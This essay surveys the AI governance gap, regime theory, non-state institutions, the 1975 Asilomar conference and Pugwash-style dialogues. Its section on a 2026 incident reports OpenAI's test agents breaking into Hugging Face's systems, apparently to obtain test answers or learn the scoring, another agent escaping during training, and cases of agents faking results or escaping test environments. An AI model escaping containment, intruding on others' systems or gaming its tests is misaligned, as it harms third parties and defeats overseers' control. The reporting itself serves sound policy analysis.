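# The AI governance gap and whether non-state moral or scientific institutions can fill it

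## What the AI governance gap is and what filling it would take

The AI governance gap is the difference between what governing advanced artificial intelligence requires and what existing institutions do. The term mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems and offer them across borders. Each company has to obey the laws of the places where it operates, but no body can set binding rules for all of them, check that they comply, and act when they don't. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report from a UN expert group called the High-level Advisory Body on AI, describes a "global governance deficit" in which compliance "often rests on voluntarism".

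Governments are the obvious candidates to close the gap, but they have been slow, so attention has turned to churches, national academies, networks of scientists and humanitarian organisations. These non-state institutions do not act on a government's authority, but many people trust them. Whether they can close the gap depends on what that requires.

### Regimes and their six functions

Political scientists call what is missing a regime. Stephen Krasner gave the standard definition in 1982: a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, explicit or implicit, around which actors' expectations converge in a given area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about fact, cause and right conduct, such as the belief that the spread of nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations. Rules prescribe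 or forbid specific acts, and decision-making procedures are the practices for making and carrying out collective choices. Shared expectations are the most important part of the definition, so an unwritten practice may count as a regime if everyone relies on it, but a treaty that no party expects the others to keep does not.

AI governance has many principles. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that had found 200 sets of AI ethics principles and frameworks by 2023, and other work that found considerable agreement among such documents. The shortage is in the items further down Krasner's list. It is easier to see when compared with what a working regime does, and other fields suggest six functions.

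1. Establishing facts. Somebody finds out what happened, or what is likely to happen, and the parties accept the finding. When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down opens an investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation. The manufacturer's engineers assist but do not run it, and its purpose is to prevent the next crash rather than to assign blame.
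2. Setting norms. Actors agree on what decent conduct looks like, often before any law exists. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force when the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948. Later treaties turned much of it into law.
3. Making binding rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to forgo them and to accept inspection.
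4. Verifying compliance. Someone other than the party concerned checks that it keeps its commitments. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, seal containers, mount cameras, and compare what they find with what the state declared.
5. Enforcing and remedying. Somebody can stop the conduct and make good the harm. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and a separate treaty makes airlines liable to passengers and their families.
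6. Representing those affected. At the International Labour Organization's annual conference each country has two government delegates, one delegate for employers and one for workers, and each of the four votes individually.

The functions do not all need the same kind of authority. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, draws on expert workshops held in 2023 and a five-part framework for international AI governance. It argues that only the part with (limited) enforcement powers needs a treaty. A technical body that tracks standards, a toolbox for certification and a global observatory for AI could all begin as soft law, meaning norms, codes and standards that are not legally binding. Soft law can still constrain people in practice, through, for example, the conditions an insurer sets for cover or the ethical principles researchers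 must follow to publish.

If they are right, a body without state power could take on much of the list, provided developers let outsiders see enough to do the work.

### Five meanings of "gap"

People who speak of "the gap" may have any of five complaints in mind, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

The most basic complaint about AI governance is that rules are missing. No treaty specifies how a frontier developer must contain a model during in-house testing. When Wallach and colleagues wrote, there wasn't even a comprehensive international register of AI incidents, so no one could have been required to report to one.

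A second complaint is that rules exist but leave out much of the world. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI checked which countries were party to seven prominent non-UN initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles of 2019, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 193 countries counted, 118 were party to none. These included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none in the group of Western European and similar states.

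The count is sound but needs careful interpretation. One of the seven initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could be party to all seven. The sample also omits UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, through which most of the 118 countries have had some say. The absence of these countries is a serious fault in representation, but few of them host a frontier developer, so the developers' obligations would hardly change even if all 118 signed every initiative.

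Rules without verification are a third kind of gap, and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI is an example. Kerry and colleagues write that the OECD has developed a channel for companies to report how they apply the code. These reports are useful, but each company writes its own.

The UN also moves more slowly than AI develops. The Secretary-General's office first proposed the advisory body in 2020. It began work in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, and published its final report in September 2024. The bodies that grew out of its recommendations came later still, at a General Assembly described in the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025). Five years is quick for the UN, but it spans several generations of AI models.

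The last complaint is that AI companies have no public mandate to write the rules, which would be true even if their rules were excellent. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, quotes a UN press release on the danger that most people will bear the effects of AI "without their having any say" in the decisions. The complaint also applies to the institutions that hope to help, because the public didn't elect a pope or an academy of sciences to speak for it either.

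### Who governed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online repository where developers share AI models and datasets. AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. These agents ran on models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing internally, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in. Few events so far show as clearly which of the six functions somebody performs for frontier AI, and on what terms.

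The first facts came from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were to blame and said so publicly on 21 July.

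OpenAI then invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms. Three researchers spent six days in all on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigation excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. METR took no payment, but it used free credits for running OpenAI's models, and it values those credits at roughly $400,000.

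The inquiry had much in its favour. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, and there is no evident reason to doubt them. Air-accident investigators do not face this problem because they do not need an airline's invitation.

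Investigators disagreed about what the agents were trying to do. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own investigators believed the agents were trying to get the answers to the test OpenAI had set them. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Only a court has the authority to settle the disagreement.

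Few agreed norms applied to the incident. The Record expected it to raise questions about liability, disclosure standards and the adequacy of containment, which a mature field would have settled beforehand. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malice, but there is no agreement that intent is the right test for a company whose systems slip out of its control. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since proposed a norm under which companies would track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results.

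California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the hack. The law requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but a deputy director of that office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had disclosed the hack anyway, and it then asked California to toughen the law, which it had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic for detailed information on security incidents in their cybersecurity tests, Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports.

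There was even less verification. OpenAI announced tighter isolation of its test environments and closer monitoring, but METR's remit did not cover these planned fixes, so METR could not vouch for them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during a training run, and that the run continued for two hours after the company detected the problem. His complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control while telling investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If both figures are right, though, OpenAI disclosed far more incidents to investigators who could compel answers than it did to the public.

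Enforcement began under laws not written for AI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a US Senate subcommittee sent letters with questions. Bonta sued on 16 November, and his complaint calls the hack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted by Grande (2026) in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. He alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and he seeks an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, and a penalty of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation proven. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the credits METR used in its inquiry. A court may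 well count differently, and the injunction would probably matter more than the money. OpenAI decided for itself what remedy, if any, to give Hugging Face, and admitted it to a programme that lets it use OpenAI's models without some of their safety filters.

Hugging Face could represent itself, and it published a technical account four weeks before OpenAI did. Bonta's complaint also cites alleged incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, a code repository called RubyGems and Australian government websites, all of which were less well represented. As California's attorney general, Bonta acts for Californians. Australia can take the matter up with Washington, but no international forum has a duty to hear it. The UN advisory body had proposed a twice-yearly dialogue at which states could share incidents that overwhelmed their agencies, but sharing would be voluntary.

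### Whether there is a gap to fill

A defender of present arrangements could view the same four months more favorably. The victim, two research groups, two state attorneys general, several senators and a European regulator all acted without having to wait for a world agency to decide that it had a mandate to act.

This is close to the model that Kerry and colleagues recommend in their paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. They call attempts to consolidate international AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to the problem. They argue that developers do not fully understand what their models can do, and the models keep changing, so any single institution would have to guess at its task. A network of many bodies can try several approaches at once, and if one fails, another can continue. Small groups of like-minded countries also move faster than large groups. The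 G7 took up AI in 2016, its work led to the OECD principles of 2019, and the G20 then drew on those. A universal body would be limited to the few issues on which the United States and China agree.

Kerry and colleagues' best precedent is the internet, which no central authority governs. A loose set of organisations keeps it running, including ICANN, which manages domain names and numbers. ICANN began as a nonprofit corporation whose board was appointed by a US agency. After the US government cut the connection, the board became accountable to the internet's "stakeholders". Kerry and colleagues take ICANN as proof that self-organised governance can last at the international level. They concede that AI raises a much wider set of policy questions, and that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards.

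The precedent may be weaker than that concession allows. Arthur Stein, writing in 1982 alongside Krasner, distinguished problems of coordination from problems of collaboration. In a coordination problem, everyone wants to settle on the same solution and nobody gains by departing from it. Domain names need little enforcement because a network that ignored the common system of addresses would mostly cut itself off. In a collaboration problem, each party does better by cheating while the others comply, so the arrangement needs monitoring and penalties. Technical standards for AI look like a coordination problem, but restraint in a commercial race looks like a collaboration problem. In that race, the redundancy of a network helps only if at least one member can carry out inspections and compel compliance. In July 2026 there were plenty of members, but the reporting rule in OpenAI's home state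 did not cover what had happened. The case for dispersal is strong for the first two functions and for standards, but it has yet to be made for verification and enforcement.

Others doubt the danger rather than the remedy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Societies would then have time to adapt with their existing institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build powerful systems, because they think restrictions concentrate power and fail once someone evades them. The Hugging Face affair gives their view some support, since the company reported that the only customer content the agents reached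 was five datasets, and a state prosecutor found grounds to sue in ordinary law. But OpenAI needed a week to learn what its own agents had done, which supports their critics, because the same delay in an attack on a hospital could have led to far more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour closer monitoring of AI's uses and failures. So they too think the first function needs improvement, and they disagree with their critics about how much rule-making and enforcement should follow.

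Kerry and colleagues observe that some of those who have AI associate it with existential risk, but most of those with little of it see going without it as the existential risk. For a government with little AI, the gap that matters is the shortage of electricity, computing power and data, and a strict global regime for frontier models could look like a way of keeping latecomers out. Any institution that claims to represent those affected will have to represent people without much access to AI too.

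### What a body without state power can bring

"Non-state" is a matter of degree. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private nonprofit, but it has a charter from Congress and does much of its work for federal agencies. The International Committee of the Red Cross is an association under Swiss law, but the Geneva Conventions assign it tasks in wartime. The Holy See concludes treaties like a state. ICANN became more independent when the US government gave up its oversight role. In China, a network of universities and research institutes does work on AI safety that government institutes do elsewhere, but it is close to the state because the country's leading universities are public. METR is largely independent of governments but needs the goodwill of the companies it examines. An assessment of any of these institutions should therefore consider which governments or companies could cut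 off its money or access.

Such a body lacks legal power and relies first on trust. Moral authority is influence that comes from being trusted to judge right and wrong, and epistemic authority comes from being trusted to know the facts. An institution with either may also become a convenor, bringing together parties who would not accept an invitation from one another. Some institutions also have members who vote, buy products and work for AI companies. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study regulation beyond the state, list four competences needed to set and uphold a standard: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. They argue that no single type of actor has all four. Frontier developers have ample expertise and operational capacity, and a church or an academy might contribute some independence or representativeness.

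A survey of experts in 2025 and 2026 fits that division. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, found that respondents trusted academic researchers and civil society most and thought them closest to the public interest, but judged that these groups lacked the power to shape outcomes. Companies came last across the qualities of governance that the survey covered. Experts may not share the public's views, and may be inclined to trust people like themselves. Even so, the same split between trust and power recurs throughout this field.

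Three theories describe how trust might turn into leverage. Peter Haas's 1992 theory concerns epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy aim. When officials face a problem they do not understand, they turn to these experts, who then define the problem and the state's interest in it. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and bring their views with them. Haas had seen this happen in the Mediterranean, where marine scientists helped to bring hostile governments into a common plan against pollution. The mechanism works best when the experts agree, but they disagree about the gravest risks of AI, and many of those who know the systems best work for AI companies. Wallach and colleagues complain that policymakers depend heavily on research by those same companies.

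Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 model of how norms spread centres on persuasion. Norm entrepreneurs, people or groups with a strong idea of proper conduct, first persuade a few states to adopt a norm. Once perhaps a third of all states have adopted it, a cascade tends to follow, in which others join largely to keep their standing. Eventually the norm becomes so habitual that few people question it. Women's suffrage is one of their examples. They add that some states are critical, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China. A campaign could win over all 118 countries in the UN's count, well over a third of all states, and still change nothing where companies train frontier models.

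Abbott and Snidal's own contribution is the idea of orchestration, in which an international organisation that cannot command companies enlists an intermediary that can influence them and supports it with money, expertise or endorsement. The intermediary chooses to take part and influences the companies by voluntary means. The UN Environment Programme did this when it backed the Global Reporting Initiative, a non-state body whose standards many large companies now use to report on their environmental and social record. Orchestration gives a non-state institution a way to reach companies directly without waiting for a treaty, but it needs an orchestrator with a clear aim and companies that see some advantage in cooperating.

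All of these routes eventually depend on governments. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) examined international AI forums up to mid-2025 and found that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out even soft-law commitments, however blurred the line between states and other participants may look. Ebner and colleagues are more hopeful about informal diplomacy, but they offer it as a bridge to binding regulation, not a replacement for it. They consider cooperation most feasible in the near term on capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risk, because none of these requires anyone to share sensitive details or access to computing power, whereas verification would require both.

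## The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, when the technique was about two years old and no government had rules for it, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of American biomedical research, turned those precautions into rules for its grantees. People who want AI researchers to restrain themselves often cite the episode as a precedent.

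### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that some suspected of causing cancer in humans, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer gene, so he telephoned Berg. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) recounts that Berg dismissed the worry at first but gave up the experiment a few months later.

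Others soon found an easier method. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) spliced DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. When Boyer announced the result at a conference that June, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the academy returned the problem to the biologists by appointing Berg to lead a committee. By then researchers were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment Berg had abandoned.

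In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. It also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines. So from the start, the academy's committee wanted a government agency to take over.

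Cohen and Boyer also signed the letter, so the people best placed to do the experiments had promised not to do them. Berg later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium, but nobody inspected laboratories to verify this.

### How the participants matched risk to containment

Agreement at Asilomar was far from certain. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, now opposed both the pause and any declaration by the meeting, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. But three working groups had already begun to classify experiments by risk, which gave participants something more specific to discuss than whether the research was safe.

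The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out two principles. Researchers should make containment part of an experiment's design, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as filters and air locks, or biological, using bacteria and plasmids unable to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed on four levels of containment.

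| Level | Main precautions | Typical experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | DNA from cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria or plasmids | DNA from animal viruses, mammals and birds |
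| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some work with disease-causing organisms |

The participants deferred experiments they considered too dangerous for any of the four containment levels. These were work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. The participants described the levels assigned to other experiments as provisional and expected them to rise or fall with later evidence. They also agreed to share the weakened bacteria freely with any interested researcher, so that laboratories could reduce the risk without developing their own.

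Governments were only months behind the academy. The statement cites a report that a British working party had presented to Parliament in January 1975, and the NIH had already formed its advisory committee. In those months, the scientists settled what the official rules would look like.

### How a promise became a rule, and why it held

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses the philosophy of language to describe the scientists' commitment as a promise, which binds only the people who make it. The NIH had the authority to turn that promise into an obligation for a whole field. Its committee, mostly biomedical researchers, drafted guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. At a public hearing, critics objected that too little was known about the risks, that privately funded research would escape the guidelines, and that the public had too small a part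 in the discussion. The NIH published the guidelines in the summer of 1976 largely as the experts had recommended.

Several things favoured compliance. Few laboratories could do the work, and the people who ran them knew one another and needed one another's materials. Cohen had isolated the plasmid and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme for cutting DNA, so a biologist who defied the committee might have had to ask two of the signatories for supplies. Most of the research ran on public money, and after 1976 a laboratory that broke the guidelines put its grants at risk. Before then, biologists who waited lost some time and perhaps priority for a discovery, but they seldom lost their income.

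Commercial interests were weak but present. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter. Berg knew of the application and worried that publicity about it would derail the safety talks. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first experiments, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar and recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it. Stanford later proposed requiring licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines, but Yi finds little evidence that the patent regulated anyone's conduct.

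Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and within two years of the conference, competition to clone the insulin gene had strained the guidelines. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues learned of the breach on 4 February but continued to work with the resulting bacteria for about a month before destroying them. The NIH relied on laboratories to report on themselves, and the university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech then avoided the guidelines lawfully by building an artificial insulin gene, since the rules dealt with natural DNA.

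The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978. *Scientific slop*, an article on generative AI in genomics, attributes the relaxation to competitive pressure. Yi also mentions new evidence that the genes of higher organisms contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, so an escaped bacterium was less likely to make use of those genes. Both probably played a part, but if the evidence mattered most, the system worked as the conference participants had intended.

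The safety record is similarly ambiguous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues for AI regulation, cites Asilomar as proof that careful controls need not impede science, and points to decades of research without a documented public health incident. That record shows that the controls were compatible with a great deal of progress, but not that they prevented a disaster, because the experiments may have been fairly safe all along.

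### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and biological warfare. He called biological warfare "very serious" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with it. A working group had wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons. Berg and Baltimore resisted, and the participants settled for a sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had by then begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

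In the organisers' defence, states were already dealing with biological weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after Asilomar. In 1980 its members confirmed that it covered recombinant DNA. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the two events, one the work of individual scientists and the other of states. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet weapons programme continued in spite of it. A statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped that programme, but it might have made more biologists think of misuse as their problem.

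Critics also objected to how participants were chosen. Berg appears to have picked most of them himself. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but decided against it. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the conference that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation". Berg later wrote that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", which *Trust in Science* quotes in a discussion of gene editing. His remark suggests that the scientists wanted to protect their autonomy as well as the public.

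One reply to the critics is that a narrow agenda made agreement possible in three and a half days. Another, which *Governing with public engagement* supports, is that the American committees that grew out of the conference set a precedent for public review of new uses in humans. Both have some merit, but the best reply is what the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1976. That summer, Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how the council used its public health powers to stop all recombinant DNA work in the city for three months. The council also appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders.

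The board's report of January 1977 went beyond the NIH guidelines but did not ban the research. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the board left the "philosophical issues" aside. Cambridge then wrote its own rules, and by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had local rules. These could bind companies, which the NIH could not do because the companies took no federal grants. Scheffler argues that companies came to welcome the rules as protection against sudden public opposition. If so, representation harmed biotechnology much less than the scientists had feared.

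### The AI principles of 2017 and the anniversary of 2025

People have compared Asilomar with AI for at least a decade. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites work by Katja Grace that found the two cases similar in the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers, executives and academics to the same conference centre. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the attendees.

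Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm. The principles also state that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled, and that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided. Thousands of people signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution had no legal force and no agency turned them into rules. In 2023, campaigners calling for a pause quoted the principles in an open letter and complained that developers were not following them.

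It is hard to see what an agency could have adopted from the 23 principles, because none of them specifies which systems to postpone or what precautions a given system needs. A company could sign all of them without cancelling anything. The 1974 letter was specific enough for a biologist to tell whether a planned experiment was on its list. Companies have since written more specific schemes, and Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on those for biological laboratories.

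The fiftieth anniversary meeting, in February 2025, was broader than the original and committed its participants to less. About 300 people from 25 countries attended, including artists, social scientists and representatives of indigenous organisations, and AI in biotechnology was one of five themes. They produced 27 "entreaties", or requests for engagement, each of which needed only 10 percent support to be published. Making Science Public objects that an entreaty asks somebody else to act, so a regulator has no promise to ratify. That criticism is fair, but the unity of the 1975 meeting was partly due to the careful choice of who would speak. Participants in an AI meeting that included everyone with a stake might also find it hard to promise anything. Despite the wider guest list in 2025, an open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) challenged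 the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting.

According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, the historian who organised the 2025 anniversary meeting, described three competing memories of the 1975 conference: a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation. Hurlbut (2025) is closest to the third view, arguing in *Taking responsibility* that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a time but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". The Cambridge hearings support him in part, although the distrust there led to rules that both sides could accept.

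### Which conditions of 1975 frontier AI meets

Frontier AI is as concentrated as recombinant DNA research was, perhaps more so. The few frontier developers all need large numbers of specialised chips, and many of their senior researchers know each other. Papers disagree on whether this gives anyone power over these companies. *Scientific slop* argues that restraint succeeds only where a technology has substitutes, where competitors gain little by defecting, or where regulators can control a single chokepoint, and that AI meets none of these conditions. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) identifies computing power as a natural enforcement point.

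The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the chokepoint depends on the stage of a model's development. Training a new frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, copying it costs almost nothing. A moratorium on training could therefore rely on control of physical inputs, much as the 1974 moratorium relied on control of plasmids and enzymes. But the 1974 signatories controlled those materials themselves, whereas companies and governments control the chips needed for training.

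The comparison is weakest on funding. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so no public agency can stop a project by withdrawing a grant. Companies that have spent billions on data centres would lose far more from a pause than Berg's colleagues did, and would worry that a rival might continue. In this respect they resemble the insulin laboratories of 1977 more than the signatories of 1974. The United States also has no AI agency with as much power over developers as the NIH had over biologists, and California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

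The risks also differ. Participants at Asilomar could hope that research would show their fears were exaggerated, and they could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. Researchers can learn less about a more capable AI model by testing its predecessor. AI agents can also look for weaknesses in their containment, which bacteria cannot do. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Many of the gravest worries about AI concern deliberate misuse and rivalry between states, so an AI conference could not address the main dangers if it left those subjects to diplomats.

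The Cambridge precedent may apply to AI better than the Asilomar one. AI companies need land, electricity and building permits, just as biotechnology companies needed laboratories and drains, so a local government can refuse a data centre or attach conditions to it. But Cambridge had leverage because biotechnology companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. A data centre can go almost anywhere with enough power, and a city that refuses one gains no say over the models the company trains elsewhere.

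## Pugwash and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, were almost entirely about weapons, a subject the organisers of Asilomar left to diplomats. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met there in private to discuss nuclear weapons, and Pugwash's admirers credit it with contributing to several arms-control treaties. Since 2023, American, Chinese and other AI scientists have met in a similar way at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

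### How unofficial talks between rivals work

Diplomats call such meetings track-two dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from rival states that are meant to inform the official ones. An organiser invites experts whose governments listen to them but who hold no office that would oblige them to defend a position. They meet in private and usually agree not to quote one another by name. Afterwards they tell officials at home what the other side seems to want and what it might trade. Sometimes they also write a joint text that they hope officials will borrow from.

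Governments tolerate this because it carries little risk for them. A diplomat who suggests a concession weakens his position if the other side simply accepts it, but a professor can suggest the same concession without committing his government. The government can adopt the idea if it is well received, or say the professor was speaking for himself if it isn't. Participants may also move into government later. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser early the next year.

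### From a manifesto to a sealed box

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed days before his death. Its eleven signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked scientists to meet and assess the danger. The first meeting took place in July 1957 at the home of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two people came, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China.

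The Pugwash conferences worked better when they were small. In *Pugwash 1962*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1962) compared two held in England that year, a small, informal one on disarmament and a large, formal one on many subjects. Everyone who attended both thought the small one much more useful. The large conference then instructed the organisers to hold only small, specialised meetings for the next four or five years.

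The best-documented idea to come out of Pugwash concerned a ban on nuclear tests, which needed a way to detect cheating. Explosions in the air leave radioactive debris, but underground explosions shake the earth much as earthquakes do. In 1958 official experts from East and West met in Geneva to design a monitoring network. As Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations, while two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify nine in ten events as small as one kiloton. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 stations on land, but did not agree on who could order an on-site inspection. The West wanted one after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union, which suspected inspectors of spying, wanted a veto. By 1959, according to a history in Physics Today,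 American and Soviet scientists were disputing each other's data, theories and instruments, so sharing a discipline had not kept them out of the political dispute.

In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash proposed getting around the problem with sealed, unmanned seismic stations in the Soviet Union's earthquake zones. The stations could record details that distant ones missed. The seal would stop the host from altering the record, and no foreigner would have to live there. People soon called the stations "black boxes".

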